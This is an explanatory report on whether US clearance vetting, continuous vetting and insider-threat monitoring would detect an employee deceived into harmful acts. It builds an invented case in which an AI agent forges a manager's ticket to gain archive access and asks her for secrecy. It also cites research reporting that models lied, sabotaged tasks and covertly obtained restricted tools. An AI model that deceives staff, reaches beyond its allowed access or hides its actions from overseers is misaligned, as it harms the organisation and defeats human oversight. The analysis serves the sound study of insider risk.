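# Whether loyalty vetting and insider-threat monitoring can catch deceived employees

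## What is a deceived employee, and what were the checks built to find?

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in *Defining Insider Threats*, defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. An insider threat is the potential for such a person to use that access or knowledge to harm the organisation, intentionally or not. Governments and companies vet people before giving them access, and run insider-threat programmes to detect and respond to harm by those who have it. The familiar targets are spies, leakers and saboteurs, who know what they are doing. Other insiders do harm because they have been deceived. Whether the same checks would flag these people is a separate question, and a newer one when the deception comes from an AI system.

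### An invented case

A records administrator at a defence contractor holds a security clearance and decides which people and software can open the firm's project archives, handling each request as a ticket. She receives a ticket through the firm's system, apparently from her manager, asking her to give a software service access to one archive, and she grants it. An AI agent that the firm uses for internal work, not her manager, wrote the ticket for its own ends, and the access leads to damage.

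A deceived employee is a person with authorised access who does harm while sincerely believing that the act is legitimate. The deceiver is a concealed AI source, an AI system that originates an instruction the employee believes comes from someone, or something, entitled to give it.

The case has three versions. In the routine case, the request is for one act within her normal work. She grants services access to archives every week, and this grant looks like the rest. In the unusual case, the request is for one act outside her normal work, such as granting access to an archive from a project she has never handled. In the prolonged case, she receives a series of requests over several weeks, with a note asking her to keep them to herself.

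The setting is plausible. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), a policy memo from Apollo Research and the AI Policy Network, describes AI models running on classified US military networks, and agents that defence personnel have built for themselves working on sensitive unclassified data. It lists cleared staff among the resources that such models can now reach. It also reports that models in research settings have lied, sabotaged tasks and covertly gained access to restricted tools, but cautions that behaviour in adversarial tests may not carry over to deployment. By October 2026, three US agencies had published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue AI agents, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026).

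The memo treats the AI model as the insider, acting with its own permissions. In the invented case, the agent instead gets into the archive through a person who can grant access, so someone the firm and the government have vetted carries out the harmful act.

### Who counts as deceived

What an employee knows about the act and what she wants from it distinguish a deceived employee from the other people in insider-threat cases.

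| Type | What she knows | What she wants |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious insider | That she is misusing her access | Gain, revenge, or to serve a cause or another state |
| Coerced insider | That she is misusing her access | To escape a threat |
| Careless insider | Often that she is cutting a corner, but not that harm will follow | Convenience |
| Deceived employee | Of nothing wrong; she believes the act is authorised | To do her job |
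| Employee whose account an outsider has stolen | Nothing; someone else is acting in her name | Nothing that bears on the act |

The boundaries of this category are unclear. An administrator who is deceived into granting access, and who skips a required call to her manager first, is careless as well as deceived. In the prolonged case, she may begin to have doubts, and if she concludes that the requests are improper but carries on anyway, she is no longer a deceived employee. The category depends on a sincere belief, which can change during a case and which nobody else can observe directly.

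Official and industry lists mostly have no separate category for the records administrator. CISA divides unintentional threats into negligence and accident, and counts both clicking a malicious link and mistyping an email address as accidents. A CISA infographic from January 2026 is even less specific, covering calculated acts of harm and unintentional mistakes, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Publishes Insider Threat Management Resource*. The insider-threat subcommittee of INSA, an association for the intelligence and national security community, sorts cases into deliberate malicious actions, accidental mistakes and stolen credentials. The records administrator fits all of these badly, because she did exactly what she meant to do, did it competently, and never lost control of her credentials. Aviv Nahum, head of the security firm Above Security, gives a closer description in SecureWorld's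 *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), which quotes him as saying that an insider can be "completely unaware that they are helping an attacker".

The most careful definition is the work of CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University. It has four parts, which Greitzer, Strozer and colleagues set out in *Analysis of Unintentional Insider Threats Deriving from Social Engineering Exploits*. An unintentional insider, on this definition, is someone

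1. who works for or with the organisation, or once did, whether on staff, under contract or as a business partner,
2. who holds, or once held, permission to use its networks, systems or data,
3. who acts, or fails to act, without malicious intent,
4. and who unwittingly causes harm, or makes serious future harm substantially more likely, to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the organisation's assets.

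The CERT Insider Threat Team's 2013 definition did not include the word "unwittingly", according to *Unintentional Insider Threats* (2014). The team added it after studying social engineering, the manipulation of people into harmful acts whose effect they do not see, to stress that such insiders mostly do not know or understand the impact of what they do. The definition still covers more than deceived employees. CERT's own example is a guard who neglects to check every badge and so lets in an arsonist. He knows he is breaking a rule but does not know it will lead to a fire. The records administrator, unlike the guard, believes she is following the rules.

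Of the 110 cases of unintentional harm in CERT's collection, 44 began with phishing or another form of social engineering, and 29 of those 44 had more than one stage. These are publicly reported incidents, and the CERT Insider Threat Team warns that organisations are reluctant to report them, so the share cannot serve as a base rate (how common the harmful case is among everyone checked). The cases also differ in kind from the invented one. CERT defines them by an outsider's electronic entry, which the outsider then exploits with malicious software or the victim's login. In the invented case nobody breaks in, and the employee carries out the harmful step herself, on her own authority.

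### From loyalty to monitoring

The official US definition of insider threat covers the administrator. NIST's glossary entry *insider threat*, which reproduces a 2015 national-security glossary, defines it as the threat that an insider will use authorised access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to harm the security of the United States. The harm may come through espionage, terrorism, unauthorised disclosure, or simply the loss or degradation of resources. Pistillo and colleagues quote the same wording from the government's 2012 standards and conclude that insider risk does not require malicious intent, so it includes insiders who think their actions are righteous or harmless. On that reading, the administrator is an insider threat once she closes the ticket.

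Much of the vetting and monitoring system is older than the definition and was designed to find other kinds of people. In 1953 President Eisenhower replaced an earlier loyalty programme with *Executive Order 10450* (1953), which required federal employees to have "complete and unswerving loyalty to the United States". Section 8 lists what investigators should find out, and nearly every item concerns bad character or deliberate conduct, namely dishonesty, habitual drunkenness, espionage, sympathetic association with spies or revolutionaries, and intentional disclosure of secrets. Two items come closer to describing a deceived employee. One is illness that may seriously affect judgment. The other is any fact suggesting that "coercion, influence, or pressure" may lead the person to act against the national interest. Deception is arguably a form of influence, but the investigator needs some fact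 about the person that points to it, and a false ticket that arrives years later provides no such fact at the time of the investigation.

President Clinton's *Executive Order 12968* (1995) set the modern standard for access to classified information, and it applies to contractors' staff as well as civil servants. A person's history must affirmatively indicate loyalty, strength of character, honesty, discretion and sound judgment, and freedom from "conflicting allegiances and potential for coercion". Of these qualities, only sound judgment has an obvious bearing on whether someone falls for a false instruction. Employees must consent to searches of their bank, credit and foreign-travel records, and the grounds for requesting those records include excessive debt and unexplained wealth. The order also called for common adjudicative guidelines, the criteria (now 13) by which officials grant or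 refuse a clearance.

The 1995 order also requires anyone who holds classified information to verify that a prospective recipient is eligible and needs to know it, and to challenge requests for access that "do not appear well-founded". If the archive is classified, the administrator must therefore assess the request itself, regardless of her own loyalties. But a successful deception makes the request appear well-founded, so she may see no reason to challenge it. The order's sanctions for granting improper access apply only to employees who do so "knowingly and willfully". She did not, so the order treats her act as a failure to verify at most, and sets no penalty for it.

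Programmes aimed specifically at insiders came later, in response to a deliberate leak. The National Insider Threat Task Force traces its creation to the release of thousands of classified files by WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents. President Obama established the task force in *Executive Order 13587* (2011), which told every agency with access to classified networks to run a programme for detecting and preventing insider threats. The order does not define "insider threat". It introduced a different kind of tool, since the programme was to combine security and counterintelligence with "user audits and monitoring". Binding minimum standards were to follow within a year.

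Obama's *Memorandum on the National Insider Threat Policy and Minimum Standards* followed in November 2012. It refers to employees "who may represent a threat to national security" and lists espionage and violence against the government among the dangers. The standards are more neutral about motive, requiring agencies to gather threat-related information, analyse it centrally and respond to it. For cleared contractors such as the administrator's firm, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) lists a programme with a cleared senior official in charge, self-assessments, training and network monitoring.

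The definition of an insider threat is wide, but the picture of the culprit has stayed fairly narrow. The Defense Department's training material, DISA's *Cyber Awareness Challenge 2024 Insider Threat* (2024), opens with the "wittingly or unwittingly" definition and then, on the same page, gives figures on known American spies: 80% had shown behaviour of security concern, 25% had gone through a life crisis and 70% had volunteered. A person who volunteers to spy is very different from a deceived employee. CISA's revised guide of September 2026 discusses outsiders who use AI to trick staff, but SecureWorld notes that it leaves out the risks that AI systems themselves pose.

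### The dispute

Four checks do most of the work in vetting and monitoring:

- A background investigation is an inquiry into a person's history before an agency grants access.
- Continuous vetting is the automated, repeated checking of outside records on people who already hold access.
- Observation and questioning by people covers what colleagues and managers notice and what interviewers ask.
- Behavioural analytics is software that learns a user's normal computer activity and scores departures from it.

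One position is that checks of motive would not flag the administrator, because they cannot find a person who has no bad motive. Vetting relies on indicators, which are observable signs, such as debt, resentment or a foreign tie, that are linked to a willingness to betray. If deceived employees show these indicators no more often than their colleagues, a check built on them will flag deceived and harmless staff at the same rate, so its detection rate will equal its false-alarm rate. For example, if it flags 2% of harmless people, it will also flag about 2% of deceived people, and a flag will give no information about whether someone has been deceived.

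Greitzer and colleagues cite research in which people who were more trusting or more obedient to authority were more likely to fall for social engineering. A vetting system that rewards willingness to follow rules could conceivably favour some of the same people. However, obeying regulations is a different habit from obeying whoever seems to be in charge, and the research did not include cleared staff.

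The opposing position is that some checks don't depend on motive because they look at acts. A log records that the administrator opened the archive to a new service, whatever she was thinking. The best precedent is stolen accounts, where security teams expect monitoring to catch the intruder even though the account's owner has no bad motive. When the 2012 standards appeared, Jaime Blasco of AlienVault Labs told SecurityWeek that better monitoring inside agencies would also help them detect outsiders using employees' stolen credentials. Supporters of this position can also argue that, because the official definition already covers unwitting harm, a programme that follows it should treat a dangerous act as a reason to ask questions even when the person is beyond suspicion.

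The precedent is weaker than it looks, however, because an intruder in a stolen account tends to behave unlike its owner, whereas a deceived employee is the owner, working from her usual desk. Rex Booth, the security chief at SailPoint, told SecureWorld that when legitimate credentials are in use it is "incredibly difficult" to tell malice from a mistake or a compromised account. He was talking about finding the cause of an act that somebody has already noticed, and in the routine case there may be nothing to notice.

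The two positions therefore conflict less than they seem to. The argument about motive applies mainly to background investigations and continuous vetting, while the argument about acts applies to behavioural analytics and, to some extent, alert colleagues. The two sides disagree mainly about how often a deceived employee's act would stand out from her ordinary work. The routine case supports the sceptics, while in the unusual case monitoring has something to detect. The prolonged case is harder to classify, because a series of grants may leave a pattern in the logs, but the request for secrecy discourages her from telling her manager, the one person who could expose the deception at once.

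## Would a background investigation find anything?

The records administrator went through a background investigation before her firm gave her any access, and so before the false ticket existed. In all three versions of her case, the investigator meets the same person with the same history, whether she will later receive one ordinary request, one odd request or a series of secret ones. The investigation can therefore help only if something in her past shows that she is unusually easy to deceive, or if the process as a whole selects people who are hard to deceive.

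### How officials decide on a clearance

*The Personnel Vetting Process*, a guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues at the research institute RAND, describes the steps. The administrator cannot apply for a clearance on her own, so a government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor her. She fills in a detailed questionnaire, and the agency checks her identity, citizenship and credit and searches federal financial and law-enforcement databases. It may then let her start work on an interim clearance.

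Next, an investigator verifies her answers, gathers records and, where the position requires it, interviews her and people who know her. In her interview, the investigator checks that the questionnaire is accurate and complete and asks about gaps or contradictions. An adjudicator, who is a trained government official, then reviews the file and decides whether she is eligible. Some agencies also require a polygraph or a psychological examination. Even if she is eligible, she can use an archive only if the agency grants the clearance and she has a proven need to know the particular information.

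DCSA carries out more than 95% of federal background investigations. DCSA (2025) counted over 2.6 million of them in fiscal year 2025, and the agency is starting to use AI to speed them up. DiMolfetta (2026), in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*, quotes a DCSA official on using AI for "little tiny decisions" that then go up to a human. Faster investigations do not change the criteria for granting a clearance.

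Those criteria are the 13 guidelines in the *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), also known as SEAD 4. The Director of National Intelligence issued them as Security Executive Agent, the official who oversees clearance policy. They cover allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour, personal conduct, finances, alcohol, drugs, psychological conditions, crime, the handling of protected information, outside activities and the use of information technology. Each guideline lists conditions that may disqualify a person and conditions that may offset them. Under the "whole-person concept", the adjudicator weighs all the reliable information about someone, favourable and unfavourable, past and present, to reach "an overall common sense judgment" rather than a score. Any remaining doubt counts against the applicant.

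The Security Executive Agent admits that there is "no positive test for allegiance", only negative indicators, such as supporting acts against the United States or putting another country's interests above American ones. According to a report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), President Clinton's 1995 order requires ten qualities in anyone with access to secrets, but an adjudicator can directly verify only one, US citizenship. She has to infer the other nine, including loyalty, honesty and sound judgment, from a person's conduct. In practice, people count as loyal if investigators find no sign of disloyalty.

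This method gives the right answer in the administrator's case. She is loyal, nothing in her history suggests otherwise, and the adjudicator clears her. But her loyalty does not affect whether a ticket that arrives years later is genuine.

### The administrator under the guidelines

Five of the 13 guidelines come near her case. The table gives the conditions in each that fit it best.

| Guideline | What can count against a person | What can excuse it |
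|---|---|---|
| A: allegiance | Involvement in, or support for, acts such as sabotage or espionage | She did not know of the unlawful aims, and cut ties on learning of them |
| B: foreign influence | Foreign contacts or interests that raise the risk of manipulation or pressure | The contact is casual and infrequent, or she reported it promptly |
| E: personal conduct | Conduct, or hiding it, that leaves her open to manipulation by any person or group | She has taken steps to reduce the vulnerability |
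| K: handling protected information | Breaking the rules, deliberately or negligently, with damage to national security | The breach was inadvertent, she reported it promptly, and there is no evidence of compromise and no pattern; or her instructions were unclear |
| M: use of information technology | Misuse, deliberate or negligent, with damage to national security | It was unintentional, and she promptly tried to correct it and told the right people; or her instructions were unclear |

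Guideline B has the most promising wording, since it covers circumstances in which a person may be "manipulated or induced" into giving help. But the help has to go to a foreign person, group, organisation or government, and the evidence for the risk consists of foreign ties such as relatives, friends and business interests. The AI agent that wrote the ticket belongs to the administrator's own firm. Even if a foreign state had secretly taken control of the agent, an investigator would find nothing under Guideline B unless the administrator also had foreign ties.

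Guideline E covers manipulation by a foreign intelligence service "or other individual or group", so the source doesn't have to be foreign. But the vulnerability has to come from something the person has done. The first example is an activity that would damage the person's standing if it became known, which would leave them open to blackmail, but an employee with nothing to hide can still believe a false ticket.

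Guidelines K and M concern acts, so when the administrator applies, only a record of careless security in an earlier job could count against her. Otherwise they become relevant only after the damage, when an adjudicator decides whether she keeps her eligibility. Protected information includes proprietary data as well as government secrets, so the archive almost certainly qualifies. If she skipped a required call to her manager before granting access, the adjudicator could find her negligent. If she followed every procedure and the ticket was still false, she arguably broke no rule.

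The guidelines' allowances do not fit her case well. Guideline K's allowance for inadvertent breaches requires no evidence of compromise and no sign of a pattern. In the invented case the access led to damage, so she fails the first condition however innocent she was, and in the prolonged case the repeated grants also look like a pattern. Guideline M sets neither condition, so an adjudicator could excuse the same act under M but not under K. Both guidelines allow for unclear instructions, but hers were clear, though false. It is also unclear how prompt reporting would apply, because she cannot report a deception until she learns of it. She may do better under a more general allowance in both guidelines, for conduct in circumstances so unusual that it is unlikely to happen again.

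Guideline A would protect a deceived employee accused of supporting sabotage, because she did not know what she was helping with. The excuse is written for someone unaware of the aims of an "individual or organization". An AI agent is strictly neither, but an adjudicator would probably stretch the wording to include one.

The factors that apply to every guideline favour her more clearly. The Security Executive Agent tells adjudicators to consider nine of them, including whether the person took part knowingly, how voluntary their participation was, and what motivated them. The administrator did not know what she was taking part in, agreed to it only because of a false belief, and wanted to do her job. But adjudicators must also consider how likely the conduct is to recur, and someone who believed one convincing ticket may well believe the next. Because doubt counts against her, she could lose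 her clearance even if nobody thought she was disloyal.

Under Guideline E, deliberately concealing relevant facts from an employer or a security official can disqualify a person. In the prolonged case, a security officer might ask the employee about the grants, and she might hold something back because she thinks her manager told her to keep the matter quiet. She would then show an indicator meant for people who lie about themselves. Guideline E excuses concealment that followed professional advice, but only if the advice came from a lawyer or from someone whose job includes advising her on security processes, and an ordinary manager is probably neither.

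The guidelines give an adjudicator a reasonable way to tell a deceived employee from a malicious insider once the facts are known, but very little help in identifying the deceived employee beforehand.

### Whether investigations predict later conduct

That conclusion rests on the wording of the guidelines, and evidence could overturn it. No guideline mentions being fooled by a false instruction, but adjudicators might still notice something in people's histories that predicts careful conduct. To find out, researchers would have to follow cleared people for years and compare their later conduct with what investigators found.

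Counting the problems investigators find would not show how well background investigations work. Investigators probably find foreign ties and money problems far more often than direct evidence of disloyalty, since people who mean to betray secrets have every reason to hide it, and those who expect to fail may never apply. If investigations deter such people, having few disloyal applicants is partly a sign of success. The count also wouldn't show which applicants later did harm, whether on purpose or by mistake.

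The Defense Department set up a research centre for personnel security in 1986. According to the ODNI report, the centre played an important role in the first common guidelines, which appeared in 1997. Officials revised the guidelines in 2005. Neither version came with a comprehensive review of the reasoning behind it, according to the report.

For its own in-depth review, ODNI drew on social science research and on separate focus groups of outside academics and people who worked in personnel security. It concluded that the 2005 guidelines, then in force, were sound in structure and content but needed updating. This was a considered professional judgement, not the result of comparing cleared people's files with their later records. ODNI also acknowledged that no one could reasonably expect adjudication always to admit the right people and exclude the wrong ones, which is why agencies need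 other layers of security.

According to ClearanceJobs (2017), officials studied the guidelines and consulted other agencies for eight years before the Director of National Intelligence signed the new version in December 2016. One proposal in the ODNI report would have renamed Guideline A "Acts against the United States" and treated allegiance as a concern of several other guidelines. The new version kept the title "Allegiance to the United States". The rejected name would have been more accurate, since every disqualifying condition under Guideline A is an act, an association or an expressed sympathy.

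The largest study since then still does not fill the gap. *Behavioral Analysis of Background Investigations (BABI) Study Phases I and II* describes how MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, analysed more than 47,000 investigation cases between 2022 and 2025. Nobody had analysed the data systematically before because their structure was so inconsistent. The researchers put questionnaires, interview notes and records into a standard form, labelled them by hand, and compared the cases that adjudicators decided favourably with those they did not. Follow-up work covered foreign ties, cannabis, finances, crime, and whether video interviews differed from in-person ones.

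The outcome in that study is the adjudicator's decision. The study can therefore show which facts about a person tend to sway adjudicators, and so help investigators stop collecting the rest, but it cannot show whether the adjudicators were right. If they are too hard on debt, for example, the analysis will record debt as important. Only government vetting offices can request the detailed results, so there may be findings that outsiders have not seen. Another MITRE page, *Screening & Vetting*, attributes the present methods to "good ideas and anecdotal situations", not to research into attitudes, intentions or behaviour.

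Researchers at PERSEREC, the Defense Department's personnel security research centre, examined whether the department should test all its applicants for psychological traits linked to insider attacks. *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, 2019) draws on the unclassified research and interviews with nine experts. The team found solid evidence that some traits are related to the risk, including narcissism, a tendency to anger and poor social skills. But much of the research consisted of individual case studies, and researchers had often assessed the insiders only in retrospect. Most people with these traits never attack anyone, and applicants misrepresent themselves when a job is at stake. The team judged large-scale screening premature and recommended concentrating on people in the most sensitive positions.

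At the department's request, Baweja and colleagues focused on intentional attacks and largely set aside mistakes, inattention and negligence. Their results therefore provide little evidence about deceived employees. They found that low agreeableness goes with a higher risk of insider attack. But psychologists count trust and compliance as parts of agreeableness, so a test that turned away disagreeable applicants could leave an organisation with more people who are inclined to believe a request and carry it out. Nobody has shown that this happens among cleared staff.

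Good evidence is scarce because agencies refuse access to the people whose files look worst, so researchers never learn how those people would have behaved with access. Among the people who do get access, known betrayals are rare. People also change. DHRA, the Defense Department's human resources arm, addresses why many of the most damaging spies held high-level clearances in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. It says that there may have been no justification for refusing them at the time, and that the problems sometimes developed years later. An investigation of someone's past can therefore miss a future spy, who will at least develop a motive, and it has even less to find in the past of a deceived employee who never develops one.

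Police forces provide a better test, because they often hire people despite warning signs and then keep disciplinary records on them. Fyfe and Kane (2005), in *Bad Cops*, compared all 1,543 officers whom the New York City police dismissed for misconduct between 1975 and 1996 with a random sample of their academy classmates who had served honourably. Officers with a history of arrests, traffic violations and failure in other jobs were more likely to be dismissed. Because the researchers started from officers who had already been dismissed, the study shows a correlation but does not give the chance that a particular recruit with an arrest record will be dismissed for misconduct.

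A more recent study, described in Forensic Magazine's *Study*, examined the pre-hire data of 6,075 officers at more than 150 US agencies and followed the officers for up to five years. Those with a record of professional misconduct, meaning a written reprimand, suspension or dismissal, were more than six times as likely to be fired from the new job as those without one. Frequent job changes, bad credit, domestic violence and temper problems were also strongly linked to later misconduct.

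These results suggest that background checks have some use. Clearance investigators also look for several of the warning signs, including bad credit, arrests and trouble with previous employers, and these signs predict misconduct by people in positions of trust. But an officer fired for using excessive force or taking bribes has little in common with an administrator who correctly processes a request without knowing it is false.

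### The case for reliability

The best defence of background investigations is that adjudicators judge whether a person is reliable, discreet, sensible and willing to follow security rules, as well as loyal. ODNI describes the adjudicator's aim as estimating, among other things, how likely someone is to disclose classified information "deliberately or inadvertently", and a disclosure brought about by deception would be inadvertent. A conscientious administrator may be more likely to make the required call to her manager, to notice that an archive lies outside her usual projects, or to report a strange request. If so, background investigations reduce the number of employees who fall for a false instruction, although they don't identify the ones who do.

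The police studies give this some support. If a record of irresponsible behaviour goes with breaking rules later, people with good records should on average follow rules better, presumably including rules about verification. Fyfe and Kane also found that officers with degrees were less likely to lose their jobs involuntarily, and that recruits who did well in academy training were less likely to be let go as unsatisfactory. Competence may therefore help protect an organisation too, but clearance investigators do not set out to measure it.

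But a habit of compliance can also help the deceiver, as the research on obedience that Greitzer and colleagues cite suggests. Whether it does probably depends on the firm's procedures. If the firm requires a phone call before every grant, a reliable employee will make it, and the deception may fail even in the routine case. Without that rule, a reliable employee closes a routine ticket quickly and well. An employee with good judgment has the most to notice in the unusual case, because the request itself is odd. In the prolonged case, a dutiful employee might report the demand for secrecy or might respect it.

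Even a real effect could be small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the people who would otherwise fill cleared jobs are careless, and that each of them is three times as likely as anyone else to act on a false instruction. If vetting replaced all of them with people of ordinary care, the number of successful deceptions would fall by only about 9%, because most of the people who could be deceived were never careless. Vetting would do better if carelessness were more common or increased the risk more, and worse if investigators missed some of the careless applicants, as they surely would.

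Nobody seems to have measured how well background investigations predict who will be deceived. A direct test would compare cleared people whose investigations raised concerns about reliability with those whose investigations did not, and count how often each group questioned a plausible but false instruction. MITRE's data end with the adjudicator's decision, PERSEREC's review mostly left out mistakes, and the police studies recorded misconduct. The claim that vetting makes people harder to deceive is plausible, but for now it rests on analogy.

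## Would continuous vetting notice once the deception had begun?

Unlike a background investigation, continuous vetting lasts as long as the administrator holds her clearance, so it would be running while someone was deceiving her. But the software searches records of her life outside work, such as arrests and debts, and the deception takes place inside her firm's ticket system.

### From reinvestigation to continuous checks

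Officials used to reinvestigate people with top secret clearances only every five years and those with secret clearances every ten, according to the Department of Defense's *All DOD Personnel Now Receive Continuous Security Vetting*. Trusted Workforce 2.0, a federal vetting reform that began in 2018, replaces those reinvestigations with continuous checks. In 2021 DCSA finished enrolling the Defense Department's clearance holders in them, about 3.6 million service members, civilians and contractors.

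The Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body that oversees the reform, reported in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* for April to June 2026 that 78% of the people the government vets were enrolled in continuous vetting. Cleared staff were enrolled first. According to *Federal Workforce*, a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, the council told GAO that all of them were enrolled. Among "public trust" staff, who hold responsible jobs with no bearing on national security, enrolment had reached 54%. The council plans to offer the service for low-risk staff in 2027 and to cover everyone by September 2028.

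The administrator is in the group that agencies watch most closely. At the end of June 2026, DCSA stopped offering reinvestigations, with a few exceptions. Contractors' staff now fill in an updated questionnaire every five years, under a policy DCSA (2026) announced in May. Between questionnaires, the government relies on the automated checks and on what people report.

DCSA's *Continuous Vetting* describes the process, which runs as follows:

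1. Software checks criminal, terrorism and financial databases, as well as public records, for new information about enrolled people.
2. If it finds something, it sends DCSA an alert.
3. DCSA staff decide whether the alert is valid and worth pursuing.
4. If it is, investigators gather the facts and adjudicators decide what they mean for the person's clearance.
5. DCSA then works with the person to deal with the problem or, in some cases, suspends or revokes the clearance.

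The council adds two other inputs: information from the person's own agency and investigative steps triggered by a date or an event. It is introducing continuous vetting in three stages. Cleared staff are at the second stage, and the council expects to move them to the third in fiscal year 2028.

Continuous vetting can alert officials to a problem much sooner than periodic reinvestigation. Federal Times' *All DOD security clearance holders are now subject to continuous vetting* (2021) gives two examples from DCSA's then director. One employee had a warrant for attempted murder and assault, and DCSA learned of it five and a half years before the next reinvestigation was due. Another was under investigation for ties to a terrorist organisation, and the alert came three days after enrolment. In both cases, another authority had already found and recorded the problem, and continuous vetting passed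 the information to the people responsible for the clearance.

Most alerts are less dramatic. A DCSA official quoted in Biometric Update's *DCSA rolls out continuous vetting for non sensitive federal workforce* said that analysts need to know about bad debt when it happens. But the official also said that "life happens", such as unexpected medical bills, and that debt alone does not make someone a security risk.

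### The administrator's records

The table shows how a deception might leave a trace in each type of record. It includes travel because cleared staff consent to searches of their foreign-travel records under the 1995 order.

| Type of record | What could raise an alert | How the deception could show up |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal | An arrest, a charge or a warrant | Police act against her after someone finds the damage |
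| Terrorism | A link to a suspect or a banned group | The deception brings her into contact with someone already under suspicion |
| Financial | Unpaid debt, bankruptcy or unexplained money | The instructions involve payments to her or from her |
| Foreign travel | A trip abroad that she has not reported | The instructions send her abroad |
| Public | A lawsuit or a court judgment | Someone sues her over the damage |

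Continuous vetting would find nothing in the routine case. The administrator grants access from her desk, as she does every week, and no bank, court or border officer has any reason to record it. Vetting would also find nothing in the unusual case, because her request is odd only compared with her earlier work, which the outside databases don't cover.

Continuous vetting might still produce an alert about her by coincidence. Jones's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 and NBIS* cites a council figure from late 2025 of about 1.13 new alerts a quarter for every 100 people enrolled. At that rate, she has roughly a 0.5% chance of an unrelated alert during a six-week deception, the same as a colleague who isn't being deceived. The figure covers all enrolled staff, and the rate may be higher for cleared staff alone, but her chance would still match her colleagues'.

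In the prolonged case, the deception has more time to affect her life outside work. Suppose she is later asked to buy software licences on her own card and promised repayment. If the money never comes and she falls behind on the card payments, the debt may eventually reach her credit record. An investigator who asks about it could hear the whole story, and one call to her manager would then expose the deception. A payment to her is harder to assess. Unexplained wealth is a recognised warning sign, but a modest sum she takes for a bonus may not look like wealth to anyone.

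Travel would probably reveal less. If a message tells her to attend a meeting abroad, she will think of it as a business trip and have no reason to hide it, unless the message also tells her to keep it quiet. If she does keep it quiet, the undeclared trip could raise an alert, and she would look like someone with a secret foreign contact.

Criminal and court records would come too late. According to the minutes of a committee of officials and contractors that advises on industrial security (NISPPAC, 2026), DCSA is enrolling contractors' staff in Rap Back, an FBI service that uses stored fingerprints to report new arrests. It is starting with people whose prints have been on file since May 2018. DCSA should then learn of arrests sooner, but police would arrest the administrator only after somebody else had discovered the harm, so a case would already be open.

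Even an early alert takes time to resolve. Slides in the same minutes show that average adjudication times in parts of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ranged from about 15 to 71 days. By September, DHS was reporting an average review time of 13 days. The prolonged case lasts only several weeks, and a debt would probably appear near the end or afterwards.

The act itself can enter the process only if the firm reports it. Under rules that a participant quotes in the NISPPAC minutes, contractors must report adverse information about their cleared staff, along with anything "indicative of a potential or actual insider threat". If the firm reports the strange grants, the government can reconsider her clearance. But the firm must first notice them, and continuous vetting does not help it do that.

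### The duty to report

Security Executive Agent Directive 3 (SEAD 3) also requires cleared people to tell their security office about events in their own lives, such as foreign travel, certain foreign contacts, arrests and serious money problems. They must also report attempts to get protected information out of them by trickery, pressure or inducement. Jones points out that continuous vetting does not replace this duty.

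Clearance holders forgot to report even simple facts, such as changes in marital status, trips abroad, arrests and lawsuits, and this was one reason for introducing automated checks, according to Federal News Network's *'Trusted Workforce 2.0' ushers in new era of personnel vetting*. Software can catch an unreported arrest because the police keep a record of it, but the false ticket leaves no record outside the firm.

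A deceived employee has a more basic problem than forgetting, because she can only report a contact or request that she recognises as suspicious. If the request is routine, she has nothing to report. She could hardly tell the security office about every ordinary ticket from her manager, and the office could do little with the information. If the request is unusual, she may wonder why it came to her. She would naturally ask her manager, which would expose the deception, but a puzzling internal request is not obviously something to report to the security office, as a foreign contact or an attempted bribe would be.

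The clearest warning in the prolonged case is the request for secrecy. Such a note would seem strange in many offices, but managers in a cleared workplace often have good reasons to restrict who knows about a project, and staff learn to accept this under the need-to-know rule. The administrator might report the note if her training had described this kind of deception. Otherwise she could easily think the rules required silence.

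Changes to the reporting process may also affect whether anyone notices the deception. DCSA has built an online portal for people going through vetting, and the council planned to add self-reporting to it in September 2026. In a written question to the March meeting, a participant objected that the portal would bypass facility security officers, who run security inside each contractor and help staff file complete reports. DCSA had not answered when the minutes appeared in June. An officer at the administrator's firm could check whether her manager had really sent a request, but a government analyst reading her report through a portal would have to contact the firm to find out.

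### What the alert figures measure

*Personnel Vetting* (Czyz, 2026), GAO testimony to Congress, reports that about 30,000 alerts a quarter needed review in fiscal year 2023, and that the number had passed 100,000 by the April to June quarter of 2025. Jones measured the bars on a chart from the Performance Accountability Council and estimated that new alerts peaked at nearly 125,000 in the following quarter, then dropped to about 50,000 and 53,000 in the next two. The council has not explained the drop. Meanwhile, the number of alert cases waiting for an investigator rose from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026, according to the council's supplementary metrics.

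These figures describe the system's workload. The council's official measure counts the alerts that staff have sorted and the share that contained information nobody had already reported. Each new debt, arrest or security breach would add one to the total. A high share of new information shows that the checks find things people fail to disclose, which is useful, but it doesn't show how many of those things had any connection with harm at work.

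Figures on how serious the alerts are are scarce and sometimes unreliable. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that DHS classed 92% of its alerts as low risk, 6% as medium and 2% as high. It also reports more than 500,000 DHS alerts in one quarter, which is almost certainly wrong. The March slides show roughly 15,000 alerts and about 337,000 people enrolled, so half a million would mean more than one alert per person in three months. Even a high-risk alert may concern an arrest with no link to the person's job.

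Outcomes are also unclear. The director of the Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals, which reviews decisions to deny or revoke contractors' clearances, told the March meeting that 98% of applications and reinvestigations end favourably. That figure covers vetting in general, so it does not show how many people lose their clearance because of an alert, or how many of them had caused a breach.

Contractors have asked for better data on alerts, mainly because of delays. At the committee's meeting on 2 September 2026, LaToya Coleman of the contractor MANTECH said that unresolved alerts had kept employees from moving to new jobs or programmes. According to ClearanceJobs, industry representatives wanted to know what kinds of alert the system generates and how long each takes to resolve, and they asked DCSA to involve facility security officers sooner. DCSA officials replied that they were collecting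 more data and that some people were hard to reach. They also said that industry accounts for about a quarter of enrolments. Jamison gives the industry total as 948,000, while ClearanceJobs gives it as 984,000. Better data on the types of alert could also show whether any of them concern breaches.

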